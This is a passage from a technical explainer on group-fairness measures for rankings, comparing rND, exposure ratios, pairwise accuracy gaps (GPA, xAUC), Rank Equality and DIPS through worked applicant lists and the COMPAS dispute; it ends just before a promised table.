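Singh and Joachims define three fairness constraints. Only equal average exposure, which they call "demographic parity", corresponds to disparate impact as Yang and Stoyanovich measure it. The other two, which they call "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact", depend on relevance labels.

Their disparate treatment constraint requires each group's exposure to be proportional to U(G), its average relevance. They measure departures from it with a ratio:

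DTR = [Exposure(A)/U(A)] / [Exposure(B)/U(B)]

For yes-or-no labels, a group's average relevance is its base rate. In List 1 the ratio is (0.290/0.4)/(0.414/0.8) = 1.40. A value above 1 means group A gets more exposure than its relevance warrants.

Their disparate impact constraint replaces exposure with expected clicks. It assumes that an item's chance of being clicked is its exposure times its relevance, and requires each group's average click rate to be proportional to its average relevance. When labels are yes or no, this compares the average exposure of each group's qualified members. In List 1, these averages are 0.357 for group A and 0.458 for group B, a ratio of 0.78.

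So List 1 favours group A according to the treatment ratio and group B according to the impact ratio. Six unqualified members of group A, ranked between 13th and 19th, add to their group's exposure but get no clicks.

Lists 2 and 4 both have an rND of 0, but this impact ratio is 1.05 for List 2 and 0.58 for List 4 because it depends on which members of group A rank high.

Raj and Ekstrand point out that this terminology conflicts with the rest of the field, and they argue that the exposure a system gives people is an impact rather than a treatment. They rename the two ratios "exposed utility ratio" and "realized utility ratio". Neither ratio has much to do with disparate treatment as Zafar and colleagues define it.

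The survey *Fairness in Ranking* connects the constraints to different beliefs about the data. Equal exposure suits people who think the groups' measured differences don't reflect true differences in effort. Exposure in proportion to relevance suits people who accept the relevance scores and want to correct only for the way a ranking exaggerates small differences between them.

The ratios also depend on how the labels are coded. Schumacher and colleagues added the same constant to every relevance score for five queries from a dataset of Wikipedia articles. For two of the queries, this changed which group was at a disadvantage according to the measures. The same happens with List 1 if the employer records unqualified applicants as 1 and qualified ones as 2, instead of 0 and 1. The average relevance becomes 1.4 for group A and 1.8 for group B, and the treatment ratio drops from 1.40 to 0.90,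 so List 1 now appears to favour group B.

### A list that is fair by some parity measures and not by others

Sapiezynski and colleagues generated lists that are as fair as possible for a given attention curve. For two groups of five and λ = 0.5, their method produces this order:

A, B, B, B, B, B, A, A, A, A

First place receives half of the attention, so putting one member of group A there uses up nearly all of the group's share, and the other four members go to the bottom.

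| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, top 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate, top 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Share of attention, λ = 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Share of attention, logarithmic | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Share of attention, λ = 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Share of A–B pairs won | 0.20 | 0.80 |

An auditor could truthfully report parity in the top 2, or near parity with the logarithmic discount. But an employer who interviews five people would see one from group A and four from group B. Pairwise statistical parity also shows a gap, at −0.60.

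Measures can disagree about the direction of the bias here because group A is over-represented at the first cut-off and under-represented at later ones. If a group's share of the top ranks never exceeds its overall share, no attention curve that falls from top to bottom can give it more than its share of attention, but the size of the shortfall can still depend on the curve.

### When the measures agree

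Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner (2021), in *Measuring Group Advantage*, prove that several parity measures agree if bias takes a regular form. They describe bias by a number α between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the protected group is at a total disadvantage and 1 that it has a total advantage. They make two assumptions:

- If α is at least the protected group's share of the candidates, the probability that a protected candidate holds a given position never rises as one moves down the list.
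- If α is at most that share, this probability never falls.

When α equals the group's share, every position is equally likely to go to a protected candidate. Under these assumptions, rND, rKL, rRD, exposure difference and pairwise parity all reach their minimum at the same α. Kuhlman and colleagues drop the sign from exposure difference and pairwise parity, so that 0 is the best score for every measure. They also prove that rND, rKL, rRD and exposure difference rise and fall together as α changes. The proof leaves out pairwise parity because that measure changes in jumps, but it behaved similarly in their simulations. They conclude that minimising one of these measures minimises them all.

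Skew and rRD are exceptions. Skew is negative when the group is under-represented, so its minimum is not at parity. The values of rRD become very large when the protected group fills the top of the list.

The measures also differ in how severe they rate the same bias. Kuhlman and colleagues simulated rankings in which the protected group made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the candidates. When a small minority was at a total disadvantage, rND, rKL and exposure difference gave scores of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while pairwise parity gave the worst possible score. Kuhlman and colleagues therefore recommend pairwise parity for measuring bias, especially against a minority, and any of the four for reducing it.

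The theorems are about averages over many rankings, so they don't rule out a single list like the one above. To see whether the assumptions are realistic, Kuhlman and colleagues used about 90 experts' weekly rankings of the top ten American football quarterbacks in 2019, with the two conferences as the groups. The rankings for 10 of the 15 weeks passed a statistical test for a steady trend. This is fairly weak support, because data pass the test unless they clearly contradict such a trend, and a third of the weeks still failed.

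### Formal properties and real data

The alternatives also differ in which of Schumacher and colleagues' thirteen properties they have. rND has only one, while exposure difference has eight, including giving more weight to changes near the top. But exposure difference too handles minorities badly. If four of twenty candidates are protected, its value is −0.15 when they are all ranked last and 0.36 when they are all ranked first.

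Pairwise statistical parity has seven of the eight properties that apply to it. Its extremes are always −1 and 1, regardless of list length or group size, and it averages 0 over random rankings. It lacks only the property of giving extra weight to the top of the list, and it works only when the list contains the whole population of candidates. A version of AWRF that uses an unsigned distance has only one of the properties.

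Raj and Ekstrand compared measures on data from search and recommendation systems. They tested four book recommenders, with women authors as the protected group. They also tested systems from three academic search tasks, with groups based on the economic development of authors' countries. For each measure, they ranked the systems from most to least fair, then checked how well the rankings matched. There was no clear consensus among the measures, and those that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in another.

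This doesn't contradict Kuhlman and colleagues, because Raj and Ekstrand included measures that use relevance and measures with different targets. Two of their four experiments also had only four or five systems, too few to compare rankings reliably. They left out rND and its variants because group membership was unknown for many items. With cut-offs every ten places, rND scores a list with fewer than ten items of known group as perfectly fair. They recommend AWRF for single rankings because it can handle several groups, uncertain membership and different attention curves. The published version, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2022), adds an analysis of how sensitive the measures are to such design choices.

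More recent work also reports several measures instead of looking for a single best one. Pelegrina and Pelissari treat group shares, exposure and pairwise order as separate perspectives on a ranking. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) tested whether measures of fairness between individuals could stand in for measures of fairness between groups, by comparing how the two kinds of measure ordered recommender systems. No measure of individual fairness consistently gave the same order as any measure of group fairness. The test concerned fairness to the people who receive recommendations, so it doesn't settle which measure best captures fairness to the people being ranked.

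## How pairwise accuracy measures disparate mistreatment

rND gives Lists 2 and 4 the same perfect score because it ignores who is qualified. Group-dependent pairwise accuracy uses the labels, by counting how often the ranker puts the better of two candidates first. If this happens less often when the better candidate comes from group A, the ranker makes more mistakes at group A's expense.

### Counting the pairs

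Narasimhan and colleagues define the accuracy for a pair of groups G and H as:

Acc(G > H) = P(f(x) > f(x′) | y > y′, x in G, x′ in H)

Here x is the better item and comes from group G, while x′ is the worse item and comes from group H. The accuracy is the probability that the ranker gives x the higher score. It takes four steps to compute:

1. Pair up the candidates within each query.
2. Drop the pairs in which both candidates have the same label, since neither order would be wrong.
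3. Sort the remaining pairs by the better candidate's group and the worse candidate's group.
4. In each category, divide the number of correctly ordered pairs by the total.

The pairs from all queries go into the same count, so a post with many applicants affects the result more than a post with few.

The twenty applicants form 100 pairs with one member from each group. Both people are qualified in 4 × 8 = 32 of these pairs, and neither is qualified in 6 × 2 = 12. In the remaining 56 pairs, only one person is qualified. That person is from group A in 4 × 2 = 8 pairs and from group B in 8 × 6 = 48.

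| | List 1 | List 2 | List 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified A above unqualified B | 8 of 8 (1) | 8 of 8 (1) | 5 of 8 (0.625) |
| Qualified B above unqualified A | 48 of 48 (1) | 42 of 48 (0.875) | 21 of 48 (0.4375) |
| GPA gap | 0 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |

All six mistakes in List 2 are between 10th and 15th place. The unqualified member of group A in 10th place is above three qualified members of group B, the one in 12th is above two, and the one in 14th is above one.

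List 4 has many more mistakes, and by this measure it too treats group B worse. This is surprising because the list puts the four qualified members of group A near the bottom.

### Mistakes within a group

The GPA gap misses most of the harm to these four people because the candidates who took their places are mainly from their own group. To see this, we need the pairs within each group as well. For K groups, Narasimhan and colleagues arrange all the accuracies in a K × K matrix, with a row for the better candidate's group and a column for the worse candidate's. This is the matrix for List 4, with an extra column that combines the pairs in each row:

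| Better candidate | Worse candidate in A | Worse candidate in B | Worse candidate in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A | 0 of 24 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 32 (0.16) |
| In B | 21 of 48 | 16 of 16 | 37 of 64 (0.58) |

The last column supports the opposite conclusion, because qualified members of group A rank above unqualified people only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for qualified members of group B. Group A as a whole lost little in List 4, but its qualified members lost a great deal, so whether the list is unfair to group A depends on whether it matters who benefits from a mistake.

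Narasimhan and colleagues suggest comparing these row averages when the separate cells contain too little data, or when no ranker could equalise all of them. They also see a reason to keep the cells separate when people have labelled only the groups they know well. For example, if sports fans rate a site's sports videos and cooks rate its cooking shows, it may be best to check only that the ranker is equally accurate within each group.

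With more than two groups, the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest cross-group accuracies. Narasimhan and colleagues also extend the measure to characteristics without natural groups, such as age, by comparing accuracy on pairs in which the older person is better with accuracy on pairs in which the younger person is better.

Combining all the cells gives the ranker's overall pairwise accuracy. For yes-or-no labels, this equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. List 2 has an AUC of 90/96 = 0.94, and List 4 has an AUC of 42/96 = 0.44, slightly worse than chance.

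A ranking can have a high AUC and a very large GPA gap, because a cell with few pairs has little effect on AUC. Suppose the employer lists all of group B and then all of group A, each with its qualified members first. Every qualified member of group A is below both unqualified members of group B, so all 8 pairs in that cell are wrong. The other 88 pairs are right. The AUC is therefore 0.92, but the GPA gap is 1, the worst possible.

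### What "GPA" refers to

Cerrato and colleagues first use GPA to mean the group-dependent pairwise accuracies themselves, which should be high. They also say the absolute difference between the two cross-group accuracies should be close to zero. But their charts plot "1-GPA" as a fairness score, which makes sense only if GPA means that difference. The abbreviation could also be confused with grade point average, since one of their datasets covers law students.

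The absolute difference also does not show which group the ranker favours. Raj and Ekstrand keep the sign by taking the accuracy on pairs where the other group's item is better and subtracting the accuracy on pairs where the protected group's item is better. Lists 2 and 4 then score −0.125 and −0.1875, and the minus signs mean that group B is worse off.

### Measuring accuracy with clicks

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, applied pairwise accuracy to a large recommender system already in use. They used clicks as labels, which are hard to interpret because people can click only on items the system shows them and click more on those near the top. For a small share of queries, the researchers therefore showed two randomly chosen relevant items in second and third place, in random order. If the user clicked on one, it counted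 as the better item, and the researchers could check whether the ranker would have ranked it above the other. They compared clicks that led to similar levels of engagement, such as time spent on the item, so that the measure wouldn't reward clickbait.

An example with six items, three from group A and three from group B, shows why it helps to separate pairs within groups from pairs across groups. In one case the user clicks on A1 and the ranking is A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3. In the other the user clicks on B1 and the ranking is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. The clicked item is above two of the other five both times, so the overall accuracy is 0.4. But A1 is above two of the three items from group B, while B1 is above none of the items from group A.

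In the real system, Beutel and colleagues studied a group that made up about 0.2% of all items. Overall, accuracy was 8.3% higher for other items than for this group. It was 14.9% higher in pairs within a group and 35.6% higher in pairs across groups. The researchers reported only ratios because they kept the accuracies confidential. A ratio of 1.356 could mean 0.90 against 0.66 or 0.60 against 0.44, so it can't be converted into a GPA gap.

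The 14.9% difference within groups had an innocent explanation. Many items in the small group were very similar to each other, which made it hard to predict which one a user would prefer. The researchers found no meaningful difference after removing the most similar pairs. A gap in accuracy can therefore arise because one group's comparisons are harder.

Beutel and colleagues also prove that well-calibrated scores do not guarantee equal accuracy. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 are qualified. A program could calibrate its scores for the twenty applicants by giving everyone their group's base rate, which is 0.8 for group B and 0.4 for group A. All of group B would then rank above all of group A, and the GPA gap would be 1.

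Pairwise accuracy covers only the final ordering. The system that Beutel and colleagues studied first retrieves a set of relevant items and then ranks them, so an item missed during retrieval never enters a pair. They acknowledge that they assume retrieval is fair.

### xAUC and the COMPAS dispute

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, define the same cross-group accuracy for yes-or-no labels and call it xAUC. They present the difference between the two xAUCs as a measure of disparate impact. But because this difference is based on errors measured against the labels, it fits Zafar and colleagues' definition of disparate mistreatment.

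Kallus and Zhou's main example is the dispute over COMPAS. The company that makes COMPAS had defended it partly by showing that its AUC was similar among Black and white defendants. But an AUC computed within each group does not measure how well a score ranks Black defendants against white ones. To examine these cross-group comparisons, Kallus and Zhou trained their own risk model on the COMPAS data, counting people who did not reoffend within two years as the better candidates and people who reoffended violently as the worse ones.

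| Pairs compared | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both Black | 0.737 |
| Both white | 0.701 |
| Black non-reoffender and white reoffender | 0.604 |
| White non-reoffender and Black reoffender | 0.813 |

The accuracies within each group suggest that the model works slightly better for Black defendants, but the cross-group accuracies differ by 0.21, to their disadvantage. A different learning algorithm produced almost the same pattern, so the choice of model doesn't explain it.

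Such a gap can appear whenever one group's scores are uniformly lower. Suppose the scores of qualified and unqualified people each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and qualified people average one point more. The accuracy is then 0.76 within each group. If the program takes half a point off everyone in group A, their relative order stays the same, so the accuracy within the group is still 0.76. But the accuracy for qualified members of group A against unqualified members of group B falls to 0.64, and the accuracy for qualified members of group B against unqualified members of group A rises to 0.86.

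Kallus and Zhou also split the pairs by the reoffender's race alone. The model ranked non-reoffenders as safer than Black reoffenders 77% of the time, but as safer than white reoffenders only 64% of the time. This difference is larger than the one between Black and white non-reoffenders (70% and 78%), so they conclude that the gap comes mainly from the model rating white reoffenders as too safe. A few individuals can account for many of these mistakes. The model scored 15 white reoffenders as safer than nearly every Black non-reoffender.

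Kallus and Zhou caution that the accuracies give both groups equal weight, regardless of their base rates of reoffending. Calling the gap unfair assumes that a random non-reoffender from each group should face the same risk of being ranked below a reoffender from the other group.

### Which pairs to divide by

GPA divides the number of mistakes against each group by the number of chances to make them, and the number of chances can differ greatly between the two groups. *FARE* (Kuhlman, VanValkenburg and Rundensteiner, 2019) proposes a measure called Rank Equality, which instead divides both counts of mistakes by the number of all cross-group pairs. In its example, the true order of four colleges is c1, c2, c3, c4, and the ranker produces c1, c4, c2, c3. One group is c1 and c3 and the other is c2 and c4, so there are four cross-group pairs. Of these, only c3 and c4 are in the wrong order,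 so the Rank Equality error is 1/4 in favour of the second group and 0 in favour of the first.

For GPA, c3 and c4 are one of only three pairs in which the better college is from the first group, so the same mistake counts as one out of three. The GPA gap is 1/3.

The choice makes a bigger difference for the twenty applicants:

| | List 2 | List 4 | All of group B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes against A, out of 8 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
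| Mistakes against B, out of 48 | 6 | 27 | 0 |
| GPA gap | 0.125 | 0.1875 | 1 |
| Rank Equality gap | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The list with all of group B first scores only slightly worse than List 2 on Rank Equality, even though it places every qualified member of group A below every unqualified member of group B. The total number of these mistakes is small because group B has so few unqualified members.

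*Pairwise Fairness in Ranking as a Dissatisfaction Measure* (Fabris, Silvello and colleagues, 2023) argues the opposite side, using an example of four items whose correct order by group is A, B, A, A. The ranker swaps the first and third items, both from group A. The order of groups doesn't change, so each group's share of the top places stays the same at every cut-off.

The only pair in which the better item is from group A is now wrong, so accuracy for group A falls from 1 to 0. One of the two pairs in which the better item is from group B is also wrong, so accuracy for group B falls to 0.5. The GPA gap therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, which makes the ranker appear to strongly favour group B. The Rank Equality gap stays at 0 because the ranker has made exactly one mistake against each group.

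Fabris and colleagues consider the two lists equivalent for the groups and conclude that both counts should have the same denominator. But the best item in group A was ranked below the only weaker item from group B. GPA measures how often a group suffers a mistake when one is possible, and Rank Equality measures how many mistakes it suffers in total. Either measure can give absurd-looking results on a short list with unequal groups, so reporting the raw counts helps.

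### Mistakes near the top

GPA gives every pair the same weight, so wrongly swapping the people ranked first and second counts as much as wrongly swapping those ranked 19th and 20th. Fabris and colleagues simulated 1,000 items, half from each group, with group A generally more relevant. They then moved the best 20 items from group B to the top of the list. Each of these items now ranked above roughly 300 more relevant ones from group A, which put about 6,000 of the 250,000 cross-group pairs in the wrong order. The Rank Equality gap was therefore close to zero, even though group B held all of the first 20 places.

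Kuhlman and colleagues defend counting errors across the whole list. If funding depends on a college's rank, a mistake near the bottom could force the college to close. Their FARE method shows where on the list errors happen, without giving the top more weight. It slides a window down the list and calculates the errors separately in each window, using windows of 30 people for one dataset and 100 for another. The researchers warn that small windows give erratic results, especially for a minority group.

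One test used FARE to check two existing re-ranking methods, which change a finished list to meet a fairness rule. The list ranked 100 people by creditworthiness. In pairs of one person under 25 and one older person, both methods cut the average difference in how often each group ranked higher from 0.25 to 0.03. But the average Rank Equality gap rose from 0 to 0.33 with one method and to 0.27 with the other. The test treated the original list as correct, so that list had no errors by definition, and any change could only add them.

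*Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) describes a related problem in lending. In one group, creditworthy borrowers' scores are spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1. In the other, most creditworthy borrowers score above 0.8, but a few score very low. The scores of people who default are distributed the same way in both groups. Pairwise accuracy can then be equal for the two groups, because the very low scores in the second group offset the high ones. But a cautious bank that lends only to people with top scores would turn down many more creditworthy people from the first group. Vogel and colleagues show that the measures of Beutel and colleagues and of Kallus and Zhou belong to one family and share this weakness. They propose comparing the groups' error rates at the thresholds a bank might use.

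### Equal labels

Because GPA excludes pairs with equal labels, a ranker can favour one group in every such pair without affecting the score. Suppose an employer lists the eight qualified members of group B, then the four qualified members of group A, then the two unqualified members of group B, and then the six unqualified members of group A. No unqualified person is above a qualified one, so the GPA gap is 0. If the employer interviewed only the first eight people, none of them would be from group A.

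Tied relevance scores are common in practice because many datasets record only whether someone clicked or was hired. Fabris and colleagues rounded the relevance scores in their simulation to 0 or 1 and varied how often members of group A ranked higher in a tie. The pairwise measures stayed at 0, even when the same group ranked higher in every tie.

### DIPS

Fabris and colleagues designed a replacement, Dissatisfaction Induced by Pairwise Swaps (DIPS), which addresses all three problems. They imagine that everyone on the list looks at the people above them and objects to anyone from the other group who deserves the place less. The objection is stronger if the other person's place is more visible. Group A's dissatisfaction with group B is:

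M(A, B) = (1/C) × Σ F(k) × d(i, k)

The sum covers every member i of group A and every position k held by a member of group B. F(k) is the attention that position k receives. The value of d(i, k) is 1 if the person in position k is above i despite having a worse label, c if that person is above i and has the same label, and 0 otherwise. Fabris and colleagues recommend c = 0.5, so that being ranked below someone with the same label counts as half a mistake. For both groups, C is the larger of their two worst possible sums.

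DIPS is the difference M(A, B) − M(B, A). A positive result means that group A is mistreated more than group B. In the table, the first position has a weight of 1 and each later position has 90% of the weight of the one before, as in the researchers' simulation.

| List | GPA gap | DIPS, ties ignored (c = 0) | DIPS, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| List 2 | 0.125 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
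| List 4 | 0.1875 | −0.26 | −0.18 |
| Group B wins every tie | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

When DIPS ignores ties, List 4 scores far worse than List 2 because most of its mistakes are near the top, where unqualified members of group A hold the second, fourth and sixth places. When DIPS counts ties, it detects the problem with the last list that GPA misses completely. Counting ties also triples List 2's score, so a result means little without the value of c. In the researchers' simulation, moving 20 items from group B to the top gave a DIPS of more than 0.5. Fabris and colleagues also tested DIPS on real data about startup founders.

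The shared denominator has the same drawback as in Rank Equality. If a group has few members who could suffer a mistake, the score is low even when the ranking treats them as badly as possible.

### Small samples

One of the two accuracies for the twenty applicants depends on only eight pairs, so a single misordered pair changes it by 0.125, which equals List 2's entire gap. If the employer shuffled the applicants at random, the two accuracies would each average 0.5, but the GPA gap would average about 0.25. The gaps for List 2 and List 4 are both smaller than that, so neither list would stand out from a random one.

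Real datasets can have the same problem. Kallus and Zhou tested their measure on German credit records for 1,000 people and US income records for about 30,000. The gap was 0.09 between age groups in the credit data and 0.08 between Black and white people in the income data. Based on the standard errors they report, and assuming the errors in the two accuracies are independent, the gap's standard error is about 0.06 for the credit data and 0.01 for the income data. The age gap could therefore easily be due to chance, but the racial gap almost certainly isn't, even though it is slightly smaller.

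### Equal but poor accuracies

A gap of 0 means only that the two accuracies are equal. If the employer reversed List 1, every unqualified applicant would be above every qualified one, so both accuracies would be 0 and the gap would be 0 too.

Making a ranking less accurate can improve its score. Suppose the qualified member of group A in eighth place on List 2 drops to just below the unqualified member of group B in 17th. The accuracy for qualified members of group A falls from 8/8 to 7/8, or 0.875. The accuracy for qualified members of group B stays at 42/48, also 0.875. Moving a qualified person down nine places has therefore reduced the gap between the groups from 0.125 to 0.

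*Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with nine people whose original order has a gap of 0.75. It shows two ways to interleave the groups that reduce the gap to 0 without changing the order within either group. One has an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, and the other has an AUC of 0.83.

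## Why the two measures conflict

List 1 has a GPA gap of 0 and an rND of 0.50, while List 2 has a GPA gap of 0.125 and an rND of 0. Much of the conflict comes from the difference in base rates, since 80% of group B is qualified but only 40% of group A is. The order of people with the same label can also make the measures disagree, even when the base rates are equal.

### Lists without errors

An error-free list puts every qualified person above every unqualified one, so the qualified people form a block at the top. Suppose the list contains n people from group A and m from group B, with base rates a and b. Group A's share of the block is na/(na + mb), and its share of the whole list is n/(n + m). These shares are equal only if a = b, so when the base rates differ, every error-free list has a gap between them at a cut-off placed at the end of the block.

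For the twenty applicants, group A holds 4 of the 12 places in the block. That is a share of 0.333 instead of 0.5, so the cut-off at 12 has a gap of 0.167 however the employer arranges an error-free list. But the labels don't determine the order within the block, and the employer can use this freedom to reach parity at all the other cut-offs:

B+, A+, B+, A+, B+, A+, B+, A+, B+, B+, B+, B+, A−, A−, A−, A−, B−, A−, B−, A−

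This list has no errors and an rND of only 0.09, so the difference in base rates makes very little of List 1's rND of 0.50 unavoidable. Most of the 0.50 comes from spreading group A's four qualified members evenly through the block, which seems natural when everyone in the block is equally good.

The forced gap also shrinks quickly as the base rates converge. If 70% of group A and 80% of group B were qualified, group A would hold 7 of the 15 places in the block, a share of 0.467.

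### The chance that a member of group A comes out ahead

A similar result holds for lists with errors. It is easiest to derive for pairwise statistical parity, which requires a random member of group A to be above a random member of group B half the time. Suppose both cross-group accuracies equal k, so the GPA gap is 0, and suppose for now that each group comes first in half of the equally labelled pairs. There are three kinds of pair:

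| Pair | Probability | Chance that A is above B |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified, B unqualified | a(1 − b) | k |
| B qualified, A unqualified | (1 − a)b | 1 − k |
| Equal labels | the remainder | 1/2 |

If all three chances were 1/2, the total would be 1/2. The first row adds a(1 − b)(k − 1/2) to this, and the second subtracts (1 − a)b(k − 1/2). The products ab cancel, which leaves:

P(A above B) = 1/2 + (k − 1/2)(a − b)

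This equals 1/2 only if a = b, meaning the groups have the same base rate, or k = 1/2, meaning the ranker does no better than chance when it compares people from different groups. Kallus and Zhou point out that a perfect ranker and a random one each have equal accuracies across groups. But when base rates differ, only the random one also reaches parity under these assumptions.

For the twenty applicants, a − b is −0.4, so an accuracy of 1 gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30. The value for List 1 is 0.29, because group A wins 21 of the 44 equally labelled pairs, one fewer than half.

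An rND of 0 forces a list close to pairwise parity, though not necessarily to exact parity. With cut-offs every four places, rND is 0 only if each block of four contains two people from each group. Of the 100 cross-group pairs, 80 span two blocks, and these always split evenly between the groups. Only the split of the 20 pairs within blocks can vary, so group A wins between 40 and 60 of the 100. An error-free list that splits the equally labelled pairs evenly gives group A about 30 wins, which is outside this range.

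### Favouring one group among equals

The derivation assumed that equally labelled pairs split evenly, but GPA doesn't require this. Write s for the share of cross-group pairs with equal labels and t for the share of those pairs in which group A comes first. Then:

P(A above B) = 1/2 + (k − 1/2)(a − b) + s(t − 1/2)

A ranker can now offset the effect of unequal base rates by favouring group A among people with the same label. List 3 does this. It keeps List 2's alternation but moves group B's two unqualified members to places 5 and 15:

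B+, A+, B+, A+, B−, A+, B+, A+, B+, A−, B+, A−, B+, A−, B−, A−, B+, A−, B+, A−

| | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rND | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Qualified A above unqualified B | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Qualified B above unqualified A | 48 of 48 | 42 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| GPA gap | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| A ahead in equally labelled pairs | 21 of 44 | 31 of 44 | 27 of 44 |
| A ahead in all cross-group pairs | 29 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
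| AUC | 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

List 3 satisfies both measures but is worse than List 2 by ordinary standards, because it has 14 cross-group errors instead of 6, and another 8 within group B. In the formula, lowering the accuracy from 1 to 0.75 raises group A's chance of coming first from 0.30 to 0.40, and winning 27 of the 44 equally labelled pairs raises it to 0.45, which is close to parity.

With these cut-offs, 0.75 is the highest value the two accuracies can share when rND is 0. The shared value must be a multiple of 1/8, because one of the accuracies depends on only eight pairs. It cannot be 1, because an rND of 0 always leaves some unqualified member of group A above a qualified member of group B. It cannot be 7/8 either, because that would allow only 6 such errors among the 48 pairs, and an rND of 0 forces at least 8.

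List 3 also required changing the order within a group. Cui and colleagues prove that one can always interleave two ordered groups to make the GPA gap small or to bring the list close to pairwise parity. For the twenty applicants, this guarantees an interleaving with a GPA gap of at most 0.25 and one with a pairwise parity score within 0.1 of zero. But the proof treats each measure separately, so an interleaving that meets one bound may not meet the other. If both groups keep their qualified members first and rND is 0, the GPA gap can't go below 0.083.

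Pairwise parity is easier to combine with accuracy than rND is. An error-free list can satisfy it as long as no more than half of the cross-group pairs consist of a qualified member of group B and an unqualified member of group A. The twenty applicants just meet this condition, with 48 such pairs out of 100. The employer could list the four qualified members of group A, then the eight qualified members of group B, then five unqualified members of group A, the two unqualified members of group B, and the last member of group A. Group A would win exactly 50 pairs, and the list would contain no errors. But group A would also hold the first four places, and rND would be 0.55, slightly worse than List 1's.

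If the base rates were 0.1 for group A and 0.9 for group B, 81% of the pairs across groups would have a qualified member of B and an unqualified member of A. Even if group A won every pair with equal labels, pairwise parity would require a shared accuracy of at most about 0.61.

Whether it is acceptable to favour group A among candidates with the same label depends partly on whether those candidates are equally good. A yes-or-no label can hide large differences in quality. If an employer replaced it with detailed interview scores, some of the pairs group A won in List 3 might turn out to be ranked in the wrong order.

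If the labels are so detailed that no two candidates tie, there are no equally labelled pairs left to adjust. Let q be the share of cross-group pairs in which the member of group A is better. When both accuracies equal k:

P(A above B) = 1/2 + (k − 1/2)(2q − 1)

A ranking can have both pairwise parity and a GPA gap of 0 only if each group has the better candidate in half of the pairs or the accuracy is at chance. The same condition applies to the perfect ranking that Kuhlman and colleagues discuss in *FARE*. That ranking has no errors, so its GPA gap is 0, but whether it has parity depends on how the groups are spread through the true order.

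### Conflict with equal base rates

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy both measures, but they don't guarantee it. Take eight candidates, four from each group, with two qualified people in each group:

B+, B+, A+, A+, A−, A−, B−, B−

There are no errors, so the GPA gap is 0. With cut-offs every two places, rND works out as follows:

| Cut-off i | Group A in top i | Gap from 0.5 | Weight 1/log₂ i | Weight × gap |
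|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.167 | 0.387 | 0.065 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |

The sum is 0.565. Putting all of group A last would give 0.815, so rND is 0.565/0.815 = 0.69. This is worse than List 1, where the base rates differ by a factor of two.

Pairwise parity holds exactly in this list. Group B's member ranks higher in all four pairs of qualified people, group A's member ranks higher in all four pairs of unqualified people, and the remaining eight pairs split evenly. But group B holds the first two places, so an employer with two interview slots would interview nobody from group A. Pairwise parity, unlike rND, gives no extra weight to the top of the list.

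In this case the conflict is easy to remove. The order B+, A+, B+, A+, B−, A−, B−, A− also has no errors, and its rND is 0. When base rates are equal, a poor rND in an error-free list comes only from how the ranker ordered people with the same label, so the employer can improve it without introducing any errors.

### The impossibility theorems for classifiers

The best-known results of this kind came from the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated, so the same score meant the same chance of reoffending in both groups.

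Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who don't.

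Chouldechova reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, which Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, write as:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of yes decisions that are right. Suppose a classifier has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.25 in two large groups with the applicants' base rates, 0.4 and 0.8. Its FPR must then be 0.125 in the first group and 0.75 in the second.

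These theorems don't directly explain the conflict between rND and GPA. Calibration concerns the values of the scores, while rND and GPA depend only on the order of the items. Perfect prediction resolves the conflict in Kleinberg and co-workers' theorem, but it maximizes the departure from parity in the pairwise formula, because k − 1/2 is greatest when k is 1.

A closer counterpart is the conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, note that a group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR is the true positive rate, or 1 − FNR. If two groups share the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates are equal only if:

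(p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR) = 0

Either the base rates p₀ and p₁ are equal, or the classifier accepts deserving and undeserving people at the same rate, which makes it useless. This condition has the same form as (k − 1/2)(a − b) = 0, which holds only if one of the two factors is zero.

Their example is a bank that preselects mortgage applicants for closer review. Of 6,000 experienced workers, a third would repay on time, compared with a tenth of 2,000 young workers. The table shows three possible classifiers, with the rate for experienced workers first in each cell:

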